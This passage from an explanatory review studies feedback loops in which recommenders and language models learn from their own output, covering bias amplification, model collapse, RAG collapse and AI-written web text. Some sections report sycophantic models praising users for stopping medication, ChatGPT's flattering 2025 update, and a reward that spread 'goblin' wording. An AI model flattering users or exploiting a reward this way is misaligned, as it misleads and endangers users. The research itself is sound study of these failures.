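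The Gini coefficient measures how concentrated sales are. It is 0 when all items sell equally and approaches 1 when a few items account for all the sales. On the Amazon data, one recommender, SpectralCF, raised the coefficient from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. Coffee, the most popular product, sold 36% more at 80% adoption than at 20%, while sales of electrical outlets fell by 86%. With SpectralCF and two other recommenders, the overlap between users' purchases more than doubled from no adoption to full adoption.

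The results depended heavily on the setting. On Last.fm, where 366 users chose among 9,254 artists, concentration changed little, and a simple method that recommends items similar to a user's past choices gave niche artists new listeners. On both datasets, the growth in concentration slowed over the two years. This suggests that the loop was approaching a fixed point at which many items are still chosen.

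Each user's choices also became less varied over time at every adoption rate, even when nobody followed the recommendations, so recommendations cannot be the only cause. When simulated users chose independently, 80% of the items they considered were either already popular or ones they had chosen before. The simulation therefore contained a second feedback loop that would have run without a recommender.

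## Experiments that retrain language models on their own output

Nobody can work out a language model's feedback function from its design, so researchers run the loop and measure what happens. Their results seem to conflict. Political lean and gender stereotypes grew in some experiments, but in another, traits that researchers had planted mostly held steady or faded. One source of confusion is that a skew can grow for two reasons. Near a fixed point with a slope above 1, any small deviation gets larger. A skew also grows when the slope is below 1 and the loop starts closer to the reference share than its fixed point is. In that case the growth stops by itself, at a level that depends little on the starting share.

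### Political lean in GPT-2

In 2024, Wang, Wu and colleagues studied political lean in GPT-2, a small model that was then five years old. They fine-tuned it on 1,518 American news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The resulting model wrote 1,518 synthetic articles, which became the whole training set for the next model, and so on for ten rounds. Each model wrote an article by continuing the headline and each 64-token block of a human article, choosing tokens without randomness. A separate classifier then labelled each synthetic article as left, centre or right.

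GPT-2 was politically biased before any fine-tuning, with continuations that were 48% centrist, 47% right-leaning and about 5% left-leaning. Fine-tuning on the balanced human articles lowered the centrist share but raised the right-leaning share to 53.7%. The right-leaning share rose to 67.6% by the sixth round of synthetic training, then levelled off. The centrist share stayed near 35%, so the additional right-leaning articles replaced left-leaning ones, which had almost disappeared by the sixth round.

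The text also deteriorated, and by round ten one article was mostly the words "the Iraqi" repeated. The classifier was trained on real journalism, so its high score on human articles (0.92 out of 1) is a poor guide to its accuracy on this text. Even the first model's version of an NBC News piece on immigration mostly repeated a few sentences. The classifier gave that version a 99.6% probability of being centrist, but the researchers who read it found a shift to the right.

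They tried three remedies. The first was overfitting, which Taori and Hashimoto had suggested. Training each model for five times as long slowed the growth only in early rounds, and the text got worse. Including a random 10% of the human articles in every round worked much better, as did keeping all the data from earlier rounds. After ten rounds, these two methods gave right-leaning shares of 41.9% and 42.7%, lower than at the start of the loop but still above the one-third in the human articles.

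The run mentioned earlier, in which the centrist share rose to 88.2% even though each round included human articles, is weak evidence that a skew grows in spite of human data. That run began with centrist articles only, so the human articles in each round were all centrist. The model was moving toward the 100% centrist share in its human data, so its skew relative to that data shrank.

Wang, Wu and colleagues also argue that the political shift and the decay of the text have separate causes inside the network. Across 66 fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, they compared changes in 9,216 neurons with changes in the output. The weights of 3,243 neurons tracked political lean, the weights of 1,033 tracked text quality, and 389 neurons were in both groups. Two unrelated groups of those sizes would share about 363 neurons by chance, so the small overlap fits separate causes. But the test is loose. At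 the 5% threshold, about 460 neurons would pass for either measure even if none had a real connection to it. When the researchers repeated the test with neuron activations instead of weights, only two neurons tracked text quality. That is far fewer than chance should produce, which suggests that the test's error rate is not really 5%.

### Iterated learning and a model's prior

GPT-2 moved further in a direction it already leaned. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) explains this kind of movement with iterated learning, a framework cognitive scientists use to study how languages and customs change as each generation learns from the last. Each learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every rule that might have produced the data. The learner sees a limited sample of its predecessor's output, updates the probabilities by Bayes'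 rule, adopts a rule and uses it to produce the next learner's sample.

Suppose there are only two rules, "write lists 80% of the time" and "write lists 20% of the time", and the prior gives the list-heavy rule a probability of 51%. Each learner sees two answers and adopts whichever rule is then more probable. It adopts the list-heavy rule after seeing two lists and the other rule after seeing two paragraphs. One of each is equally likely under both rules, so the learner adopts the list-heavy rule, which has the higher prior probability.

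A list-heavy learner therefore has a paragraph-heavy successor only when it writes two paragraphs, which happens 4% of the time. A paragraph-heavy learner has a list-heavy successor whenever it writes at least one list, which happens 36% of the time. In the long run, the share of list-heavy learners is

0.36/(0.36 + 0.04) = 90%.

A prior that barely differs from an even split therefore produces a very uneven outcome, whichever rule the first learner followed. This happens because the sample often supports both rules equally, so the prior determines which one is adopted. With three answers there could be no tie, and a prior this weak would have no effect. The outcome also depends on learners adopting the more probable rule. If each learner instead picked a rule at random according to its updated probabilities, 51% of learners would be list-heavy in the long run, the same as in the prior.

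Ren and colleagues prove that repeated learning can amplify the biases in a model's prior, and report supporting experiments with several language models. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes those experiments as using in-context learning, in which a model reads examples in its prompt and its weights don't change. Ren and colleagues also ran an experiment with direct preference optimization (DPO), which amplified a bias in the length of answers. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* applies the same framework to fine-tuning, with 50,000 passages per round, and treats the larger sample as slowing amplification but not eliminating it.

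Other experiments can test a prediction of this framework. If the prior determines where a loop ends up, a trait the original model already tends to have should grow, and a trait researchers plant against that tendency should fade.

### How the source data changes the shift

In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) kept the loop the same and varied the human data. They fine-tuned the first model on 8,000 human texts. In each later round, they trained a fresh base model with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 4,000 texts from an accumulated pool, then added 4,000 new texts to the pool, some from the model and some from people. Each chain had 20 models, and the researchers used five random seeds.

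For political lean, Kovač and colleagues used tweets by American senators in five mixtures, from entirely left-wing to entirely right-wing, and had a larger model judge the results. The most extreme mixtures led to more moderate output, a moderately left-leaning mixture led to output further to the left, and a moderately right-leaning one led to slightly left-leaning output. They call these outcomes reduction, amplification and inversion, respectively. A single fixed point a little to the left of neutral would explain all three, because every chain would move toward it. On this reading, the slope was below 1, and the moderate left-wing skew grew only because it started between neutral and the fixed point.

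The share of synthetic text also mattered. With general tweets as the human data, quality and variety hardly changed when models wrote one-sixteenth of each round's new texts. Losses grew as that share rose to a half, but not beyond that. With Wikipedia text, losses were largest at intermediate shares, perhaps because of how the models' tendencies interacted with the human data.

To find out which properties of the data mattered, Kovač and colleagues divided four datasets into 800 clusters of similar texts and ran two chains on each. Quality and variety fell more in chains run on clusters with a more varied vocabulary. Both fell less with high-quality clusters, and quality also fell less with clusters that covered a wider range of subjects. These are correlations, so some other difference between the clusters could be responsible.

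They also trained models on a mixture of tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs. Of the 21 statistically significant links between a property of the human texts and a later decline, only three crossed from one site to another. There were 72 possible such links, so chance alone would produce about three or four. A skew could therefore grow in one part of a model's output while other parts stay stable, and an average over all the output might hide the change.

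Whether a trait spreads may also depend on what kind of trait it is. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language -- It Restructures It* (2026) predicts that when a model trains on its own sampled text, surface features such as hedges, em-dashes and words like "however" will spread, while features that depend on deeper syntax will die out. It proposes that random sampling produces many of these surface features, and the next model then learns to use them more. A feature can be too rare for this to start, as exclamation marks were in GPT-2.

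### A loop with simulated user feedback

Wang, Cai and colleagues ran a similar political test on newer models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and simulated users leaving when the model served them worse. In the main experiments, however, these departures followed a fixed schedule that cut left-leaning articles from 40% to 22% of the prompts over three rounds, regardless of the model's scores.

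The right-leaning share of Llama 3.1's output rose to 71% with continued training and 65% with a reset, as described earlier. In an experiment with Llama 2, most of a similar rise came from training on synthetic text, and the departure of left-leaning users added little. The right-leaning share began at 58% and reached 74% on the declining schedule, in which left-leaning users departed. It reached 75% when the two groups' shares stayed fixed and the prompts were new each round, and 71% when the same prompts were used every round.

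The models sampled their training text at a temperature of 1, so sharpening during sampling can't explain the growth. But each round trained on its data five times, which may have contributed, since Sumit and colleagues found that even two passes narrow a model's answers. The test may also exaggerate the change, because it used one deterministic continuation per article. A small shift in the model's probability of leaning right, from just under to just over a half, can switch an article from left to right in the count.

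In another task, Wang, Cai and colleagues measured whether a model favoured creative or factual qualities in text. Its preference for factual qualities grew as creative prompts became rarer. Accumulation kept the preference close to its level with human data, whereas on the news task accumulation had only slowed the growth.

The third task compared easy maths problems from Chinese school exams with hard ones from international olympiads. Over five rounds, the accuracy gap between the two groups shrank, but overall accuracy also fell. The gap shrank mainly because the models got worse at the easy problems, so an auditor who tracked only the gap would have recorded an improvement in fairness.

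Text from a second model did not prevent the political shift. When Llama 3.1 supplied half of the synthetic data for a small Qwen model, Qwen's right-leaning share still rose from 62% to 72% with continued training and to 70% with a reset. Llama 3.1 also shifts to the right when retrained on its own output, so its text was unlikely to counteract Qwen's shift.

#### The rejection-sampling remedy

Wang, Cai and colleagues propose a remedy that selects the model's output before the next round trains on it. For each prompt, the model writes at least four candidate continuations, and each candidate gets the score

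1 · quality + 3 · match.

Quality ranges from 0 to 1. Match is +1 if the candidate is close enough in meaning to what the human author wrote next, and −1 otherwise. The best candidates go into the training set. The method also takes extra answers to prompts from the shrinking group so that this group keeps a larger share of the data.

This strategy reduced the political skew more than the other four in the comparison, both with continued training and with resets. On the creative-writing task, it came second to accumulation. Choosing the highest-scoring candidates without the extra answers for the shrinking group worked less well.

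The remedy selects outputs, as curation by human preference does, but it rewards similarity to human text instead of popularity, so human data re-enters the loop through the selection step. A developer needs a human continuation for every prompt and has to know which group each prompt came from. A collection of news articles provides both. A chat assistant's developer usually has no human answer to compare with and would need some other score that does not share the model's skew.

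### Stereotypes in synthetic biographies

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* tracks gender stereotypes about jobs through five rounds of training. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers from 28 professions. They compared three training regimes. In the control, the model kept training on the human biographies. In the other two, the latest model wrote a new set of biographies each round, and the next model trained on those, starting either from reset weights or from the previous round's weights.

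The models also wrote biographies in two ways. They either continued the first 30 tokens of a human biography ("seeded") or wrote a new biography from three human examples ("few-shot").

To measure the stereotypes, the researchers showed each model real biographies and had it choose between two related professions, such as nurse and physician. For each profession, they compared the model's accuracy on men and women, then averaged the squared differences. A higher score means a larger gap. The table also gives final accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which the starting model scored 42.1%.

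| Regime | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Final MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued, seeded | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 | 32.1% |
| Continued, few-shot | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 | 24.6% |
| Reset, seeded | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 | 39.1% |
| Reset, few-shot | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 | 37.3% |

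In every case, the gap widened in the first round, when MMLU scores had fallen by less than two points. This supports the paper's main claim that unfairness grows before general ability collapses. Accuracy also shifted in line with existing stereotypes, further favouring women among nurses and men among professors.

Later rounds are harder to interpret. With seeded biographies and resets, nearly all the growth came in round one, as one would expect from a loop that moves quickly to a nearby fixed point. The score then fell by more than 3 points and rose by more than 4 in consecutive rounds. With one reported run per regime, swings this large make the regimes hard to rank. In the continued few-shot run, as in the maths experiment, the gap between groups narrowed as the model got worse. It returned almost to its starting value while MMLU accuracy fell to the level of random guessing on four-option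 questions.

The paper also reports that perplexity improved as fairness got worse, falling from 16.1 to 10.6 in the continued seeded run. But the researchers calculated perplexity on each round's own training data. Synthetic text tends to become more predictable over the rounds, so perplexity can improve even if the model gets no better at predicting human writing.

### Seven planted traits

Roe and colleagues ran the broadest test of amplification so far, on Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They planted seven traits: sycophancy, hopelessness, superstitious optimism, contempt for humanity, a mystical style they call "bliss", pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and "misalignment", here meaning reckless advice. Each model with a planted trait answered questions about everyday problems. The researchers then trained the next model on those answers, starting from the original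 weights.

In these supervised runs, traits usually faded or stayed level. They lasted longer with larger training sets but did not grow. With 250 or 1,000 answers per round, the bliss trait kept roughly the same strength, in some settings for 20 rounds.

The researchers then replaced the chat answers with free-form documents, to imitate how model-written web pages enter pretraining data. They ran 270 trials with three of the traits, and only 12 met their threshold of a 15-point rise on the 100-point scale. In the examples they highlight, traits grew with 30 documents per round but not with 50.

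Amplification usually failed to replicate. Across all the retested traits, the trait grew in 43 of 170 repeats that started from the same planted model, and in only 1 of 170 when the researchers planted the trait again. The rates varied widely between traits. In standard repeats starting from the same planted model, hopelessness grew in 20 of 30, sycophancy in 5 of 40 and superstitious optimism in none of 20.

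The figure of 1 in 170 may understate how often amplification happens. The researchers had looked for the smallest number of examples that would plant each trait, and the threshold was very sharp. For hopelessness, the model barely showed the trait with 14 examples but showed it strongly with 16. When they repeated the planting with a new random seed, it often failed, so the loop had nothing to amplify. Those runs provide little evidence about what happens to a trait once a model has it.

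The 15-point threshold can also miss slow growth. A trait that starts at 30 points and grows by 7% a round needs six rounds to reach 45, so the threshold would miss slower growth in a six-round run. In the 20-round runs, growth of just over 2% a round would have been enough to pass it. A slope that close to 1 would matter little over a few product updates but could matter over a hundred.

When traits did grow, the text usually deteriorated. A model with superstitious optimism ended up writing strings of lucky emojis, and a hopeless one repeated "I'm sorry". Roe and colleagues call this deterioration a natural shield, because nobody would release such a model. Sycophancy is a worrying exception, because the most sycophantic models remained fluent as they praised users for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils.

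### When preference training amplifies a trait

The traits grew reliably only in the set-up described earlier, which combined DPO with continued training and always labelled the newest model's answers as better than the original's. Bliss and superstitious optimism grew strongly, contempt for humanity grew moderately, and misalignment hardly grew at all. The experiments used a single model, Qwen3-4B.

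Resets almost eliminated this growth, but continued training alone did not cause it. The researchers found no growth when they continued training the same model on its own documents without preferences.

The difference arises because supervised training teaches the next model to show a trait as often as the data does, so the pressure to change stops once the rates match. Copying is also imperfect, so some of the trait tends to get lost. A preference pair sets no target rate. It only trains the model to favor one answer over another, and the next round can push the model further the same way.

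A reset prevents these pushes from adding up, as in the earlier example of lists under RLHF. Roe and colleagues also updated DPO's reference model along with the weights, so the penalty for moving away from the reference never pulled the model back toward its original behaviour.

The choice of preferred answers matters as much as the reset. When Roe and colleagues took the rejected answers from the model two rounds earlier instead of the original model, the trait still grew. For the trait to grow, the preferred answers only need to show more of it than the rejected ones.

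In another DPO experiment, Wang, Cai and colleagues chose the preferred answer in each pair only by the quality of its text. Over three rounds with the simulated users, the right-leaning share fell from 63% to 61% with continued training and to 62% with a reset, while text quality improved. Continued DPO therefore amplifies traits that are more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones, rather than every skew, and text quality apparently had little connection with political lean. Real users tend to prefer some traits, including agreement with their own views, so a developer can't assume that users' choices will be similarly neutral.

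### Why the studies disagree

Much of the conflict between these results has to do with where the trait came from. In the GPT-2 experiment, the original model already leaned right, and the stereotypes about nurses and professors were in the human data and probably in the pretrained model too. Roe and colleagues planted extreme traits that the original models hardly had, and restarted training from those original models every round. If each loop moves toward what its starting model tends to do, the right lean and the stereotypes should grow and then level off, and the planted traits should fade. Most of the supervised results fit this pattern. The hopelessness runs do not, because hopelessness was nearly absent from the original models but still grew in most repeats from the same planted model.

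The studies also count growth differently. GPT-2's right-leaning share rose by 13.9 points between the first fine-tuning and its peak. A 15-point threshold would have excluded that rise, although a share of articles and a judge's score are not strictly comparable. The rise in Llama 3.1 would meet the threshold with continued training (15.5 points) but not with a reset (9.0 points). Nobody has yet run natural and planted traits through the same loop with the same measure, which would be the most direct test of the explanation based on priors.

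Continued training usually made biases grow more. The effect was largest when preferences pushed the model in the same direction every round, smaller with synthetic news, and inconsistent with biographies.

All of these models are small by the standards of late 2026, and most have fewer than 10 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned them on thousands of examples or fewer per round, whereas developers of leading models use far larger and more varied datasets. Most loops ran for three to ten rounds, too few to show whether a bias was growing slowly or levelling off.

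The measurements also depend heavily on other models. Roe and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to score each trait from answers to 12 questions. The political classifiers were trained on articles published between 2012 and 2018. Such models can score text incorrectly when it has become repetitive or incoherent, as it had when several of the largest changes occurred. Having people score a sample of outputs from the first and last rounds would help to distinguish changes in the retrained model from scoring errors.

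The table lists the main results by how each loop handled its data and weights. "Selection" means that something other than chance determined which outputs the next model learned from.

| Study and task | Old data | Weights | Selection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Wu and colleagues: GPT-2, news, 10 rounds | Replacement | Reset | None | Right-leaning share rose from 54% to a peak of 68% |
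| The same | Accumulation | Reset | None | Fell from 54% to 43% |
| Wang, Cai and colleagues: Llama 3.1, news, 3 rounds | Replacement | Continued | None | Right-leaning share rose from 56% to 71% |
| The same | Replacement | Reset | None | Rose from 56% to 65% |
| The same study: DPO, news, 3 rounds | Replacement | Continued or reset | Text quality | Fell from 63% to 61% or 62% |
| The same study: maths, 5 rounds | Replacement | Continued | None | Gap between groups shrank, and so did accuracy |
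| *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*: biographies, 5 rounds | Replacement | Continued | None | Gender gap rose from 13.2 to 19.4, or rose and returned to 13.5 |
| The same | Replacement | Reset | None | Rose from 13.2 to 17.9 or 18.9 |
| Kovač and colleagues: senators' tweets, 20 models | Sample from an accumulated pool | Reset | None | Extreme leans shrank, a moderate left lean grew, a moderate right lean reversed |
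| Roe and colleagues: planted traits, documents | Replacement | Reset | None | Growth in 12 of 270 trials |
| The same, Qwen3-4B only | Replacement | Continued | None | No growth |
| The same study: DPO, Qwen3-4B | Replacement | Continued | Newest model's answers preferred | Growth across a wide range of settings |
| The same | Replacement | Reset | Newest model's answers preferred | Growth in one configuration, ending after the second round |

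## Signs of feedback in systems already in use

A product has only one history, so it is hard to tell whether a trait grew through feedback, by chance or because the developer changed something else. Researchers can avoid this problem in the laboratory by restarting the loop from the same model many times. An experiment with a music website avoided it with real people by running eight copies of the site in parallel, each with different users.

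### Eight versions of a music market

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers. Participants could listen to, rate and download 48 unknown songs. One randomly chosen group saw only the names of the songs and bands. The other participants also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers divided these participants at random among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero.

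The experiment involved no AI, but it worked like a retraining loop, because the record of past choices influenced the next choices added to it. A song's share of downloads in the group that saw no download counts measured its quality, meaning how much these listeners liked it when they chose independently.

In all eight worlds, downloads were more concentrated on a few songs than in the independent group. A song's share also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group, which differ only by chance. In a second experiment, the website ranked the songs by downloads instead of showing them in a random grid, and success became more unequal and less predictable.

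Quality limited these effects. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between could finish almost anywhere. This pattern is expected from a loop with both feedback and an independent signal. The result does not establish that early luck lasts forever, because when counts accumulate, a slope slightly below 1 can also preserve early differences for a very long time.

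A follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), showed 12,207 participants download counts that inverted the songs' true popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. Skewed popularity data can therefore sustain itself even when it contradicts people's original tastes. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be stronger in real markets, where people also see advertising and reviews and can talk to one another.

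### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that chat assistants and their users form a similar loop, in which an assistant learns beliefs from people, repeats them to its users, and learns from those users again. This loop concerns what people think is true, whereas Wei, Xie and colleagues modeled changes in what people like.

Suppose 100 users and an assistant are estimating the same number. Each makes a new, imperfect measurement every round. The assistant combines its own measurements with the users' estimates, giving each user's stated certainty a weight of λ₁. Each user does the same with the assistant's estimate, using a weight of λ₂. The users mistakenly treat the assistant's estimate as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier estimates, so they count the same measurements repeatedly.

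Each time evidence passes from the users to the assistant and back, its total weight changes by a factor of

(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂,

where N − 1 is the number of users. If this factor is above 1, the weight of old evidence grows exponentially, and new measurements cannot keep up. The group becomes ever more certain of a value that depends mainly on its earliest measurements. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then settles on a false value with probability 1, and that it finds the true one if the factor is at most 1. With 100 users, lock-in requires only that both weights exceed 0.1.

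That low threshold depends on how the assistant combines opinions. If it gave each of the 100 users a weight of 1/100, the factor would equal λ₂, so lock-in would require users to trust the assistant's belief more than their own. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

The model also produces lock-in without amplifying a skew. The group's confidence grows, but early measurement errors have no preferred direction, so the average estimate over many runs would be correct. With many users, the errors partly cancel, and the "false" value may be close to the truth.

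Qiu and colleagues simulated how this might work with opinions expressed in words. They had 100 copies of the small model GPT-4.1-Nano play users with views taken from a Reddit debating forum, and another copy play a trusted authority that read all the views and broadcast a summary. The views were scored from 0 to 1, and on all four topics they converged near one end of the scale. On the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the average moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9.

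Under the formal model, the simulated users should have agreed near the average of their starting views, so something else must have pushed them toward an extreme. The leanings of GPT-4.1-Nano are an obvious candidate, since it played every part. The simulation included no people, and no model's weights changed.

### Diversity in real conversations

Qiu and colleagues then looked for the feedback loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over about a year. They extracted concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Their main measure of diversity depends on the size of the smallest branch that contains two randomly chosen concepts. They applied it mainly to users' messages about morality, politics and religion.

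If newer models learn from people whom older models have influenced, the diversity of users' messages should fall faster after each switch to a new version. The trend in the main measure bent downward at all three switches the researchers could test. Overall, however, diversity on these topics fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5-turbo.

A new version could attract different users, so the researchers also followed the most active 1% of users individually. All six measures of diversity fell after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. The p-value for the main measure was 0.07. Changes in who used the website could therefore still explain part of the result.

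Another possible explanation is that people divided their work differently between the stronger and weaker models, although Qiu and colleagues doubt that this accounts for the difference on moral and political topics. Users may also write different messages to a new version simply because it answers differently. That could change the trend at the release date even if the new model had learned nothing from earlier users.

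The study does not trace any user's belief into a later model's training data. Qiu and colleagues describe the evidence as early-stage and say they are unsure why the drops occurred. They suggest randomised experiments, which companies with their own chatbots are best placed to run.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

The April 2025 update that made ChatGPT more flattering gives more direct evidence that users' ratings can change a model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update's changes together weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI thinks the new reward from users' ratings probably added to the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. But the update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, and OpenAI gives no separate figure for the effect of the ratings.

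Before the release, the new version did well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. The model had been trained partly on users' approval, so a test that also relied on their approval was unlikely to expose a bias in what users approve of.

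OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, the company had concluded from usage and feedback that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's update was a single round of training, so it cannot show whether sycophancy grows from round to round. A new mix of rewards can raise a model's sycophancy once, after which it stays at the new level. OpenAI also withdrew the flattering version within days, and does not mention in its account training a successor on ratings of that version's answers. To show amplification, researchers would need to measure sycophancy after each of several updates under the same rewards.

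### A habit that grew over several releases

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models increasingly mentioned goblins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI noticed a bigger rise with GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 used such words even more often.

OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions. Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times the rate in other responses. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, a reward meant to encourage the personality tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. During training, the habit also grew by nearly the same proportion in answers without the personality.

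OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which a reward makes the words "goblin" and "gremlin" more common in a model's answers, and those answers then become fine-tuning data. It found many examples of both words in the data used to fine-tune GPT-5.5.

Even so, this case is not enough to estimate the loop's slope. The reward may have pushed each version in the same direction, so the habit could have grown without any model learning from an earlier one's text. OpenAI later removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. The further increase in that model could therefore have come from the reward, the reused text, or both.

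### How much web text comes from AI

Model-written text can also reach later models through the web. Estimates of how much there is depend on whether researchers count all pages or only new ones. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, sampled 490,000 English pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from the same archive and corrected for AI detectors' errors.

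Two other estimates cover only new material. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses the Internet Archive to study newly published websites. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026), by the marketing agency Graphite, covers English articles and finds that the AI-written share has been roughly flat since early 2025.

| Source | Text counted | Date | Share written or edited by AI |
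|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, old and new | July 2026 | 10% |
| The same | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, old and new | August 2026 | 24% |
| The same | English-only pages, old and new | August 2026 | 33% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published English websites | Mid-2025 | 35% |
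| Graphite | Newly published English articles | Early 2026 | 50%, counting only articles written mainly by AI |

The 10% and 33% figures for English pages are hard to reconcile, especially since both studies used the same detector. Bestvater and colleagues report the share of pages it flagged. Visokay and colleagues added a second detector for English, estimated how much AI text the detectors missed, and left out pages with little text. These choices may explain part of the gap, but it is unclear how much. Pew Research Center's 35% figure is also uncertain, because the center found publication dates on only about 10% to 15% of pages.

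Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written pages had an average score for positive sentiment about twice that of other pages (0.70 against 0.34) and were more similar to one another in meaning. They found no significant fall in factual accuracy or in the variety of writing styles as AI text became more common.

Only some web pages become training data. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI text appears on 27.5% of pages from the least-linked sites but only 11.6% of pages from the most-linked ones, so a developer who favours well-linked sites will collect less of it. Developers also filter what they collect. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found 36 pages of computer-generated nonsense, made by a tool called Nepenthes, in two web crawls. One of those pages had reached FineWeb, a public training dataset. Fluent text is harder to filter by quality. Documents written to corrupt a model passed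 similar filters at nearly the same rate as clean ones.

A skew does not necessarily grow even when a large share of the training text is AI-generated. Suppose 24% of a model's training text comes from its predecessor and the rest from people no model has influenced. A small skew then grows only if the model exaggerates the skew in its training data more than about fourfold. The real threshold could be lower, because people may adopt a model's habits in their own writing.

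### Assistants that retrieve their own writing

Published text can influence an assistant much sooner if the assistant searches the web before answering. Druck and Smith (2026) simulated this in *RAG Collapse* with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model retrieves documents and reads them before answering.) The loop involves no retraining, so only the documents the models read change.

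In each round, a model answered a question ten times using a set of web pages. It then expanded one or more of its answers into articles for later rounds. In one design, these articles replaced all the original pages at once, and in another they replaced one page per round. In the most realistic design, each round added one article to a collection, and a search tool chose which passages the model read.

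Druck and Smith counted a question as collapsed when all ten answers named the same items, such as products or restaurants. A question without such items counted as collapsed when a judging model found that every pair of answers it checked said the same thing. By this standard, 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (79.6%) ended in collapse. About 8% had already met it in the first round, before the model read any of its own articles. Answers did not collapse in a control test without self-written articles.

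Chance strongly affected which answer survived. A question about the best streamers on the video site Twitch was repeated nine times, and different names remained each time. The models also cited their own articles disproportionately. When original and self-written pages were both available, models cited 38.9% of the self-written pages, 9.4% of other AI-written ones and 7.4% of human-written ones. Quality explained only part of this difference, since being self-written still raised the citation rate by 26 percentage points after Druck and Smith adjusted for eight quality scores.

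The simulations left out new pages from other writers, and every added article answered exactly the question being asked. Both choices make collapse more likely in the simulations than on the real web. Druck and Smith, who work at Graphite, do not claim to have shown that collapse is already happening.

Deployed assistants do cite AI-written pages. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four assistants 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Of the cited sources they could read, they classified about 16% as AI-generated. The share was 7.3% for ChatGPT and 27.8% for Microsoft's Copilot. Druck and Smith found a much higher share for ChatGPT, 42.7% in June 2026, but they used a different detector and mostly asked it to compare things such as products and businesses. Neither study identified pages that an assistant had written from its own answers, the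 kind that caused collapse in the simulations.

### Which links researchers have observed

| Link in the loop | Status |
|---|---|
| A record of earlier choices changes what people choose next | Observed in parallel worlds by Salganik and colleagues |
| Users' ratings change the next model | Reported by OpenAI, but mixed with other changes |
| A model's habits enter its successor's training data | Reported by OpenAI for creature words |
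| AI-written web pages enter the training data of leading models | Likely, but the amount is unknown |
| Assistants retrieve AI-written pages | Observed, but not shown for pages based on their own answers |
| A model narrows its users' ideas, and the next model learns the narrower range | Inferred from changes in WildChat |
| Feedback makes a skew grow over several releases | Inferred; the creature words are the closest case |

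A developer could test the last link by training two versions of its next model, one with data from the current model's users and one without. It would then release each version to a random half of its users. Repeating this for several rounds, with each version learning only from its own half, would separate the effect of feedback from other changes to the product. The developer would need several copies of each version to distinguish amplification from drift.

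## Interventions that prevent or reverse lock-in

A developer who finds a growing skew can lower the loop's slope, reduce its noise, or move the fixed point where it settles. An intervention that does one of these may do almost nothing for the others. Fresh human data is the clearest example, because stopping random drift can take thousands of times less of it than stopping amplification.

### The fresh-data threshold

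Suppose a fraction q of each round's new data is fresh and has the trait with share p, while the rest comes from the loop as before. The feedback function becomes

g(x) = q · p + (1 − q) · f(x).

The fresh part is the same whatever the model does, so it adds nothing to the slope. The slope therefore falls from s to (1 − q) · s, which is below 1 if

q > 1 − 1/s.

If s is the largest slope anywhere on the original curve, the new curve is flatter than the diagonal everywhere, so it can cross the diagonal only once. The loop then has one fixed point and reaches it from any starting share, provided f never slopes downward.

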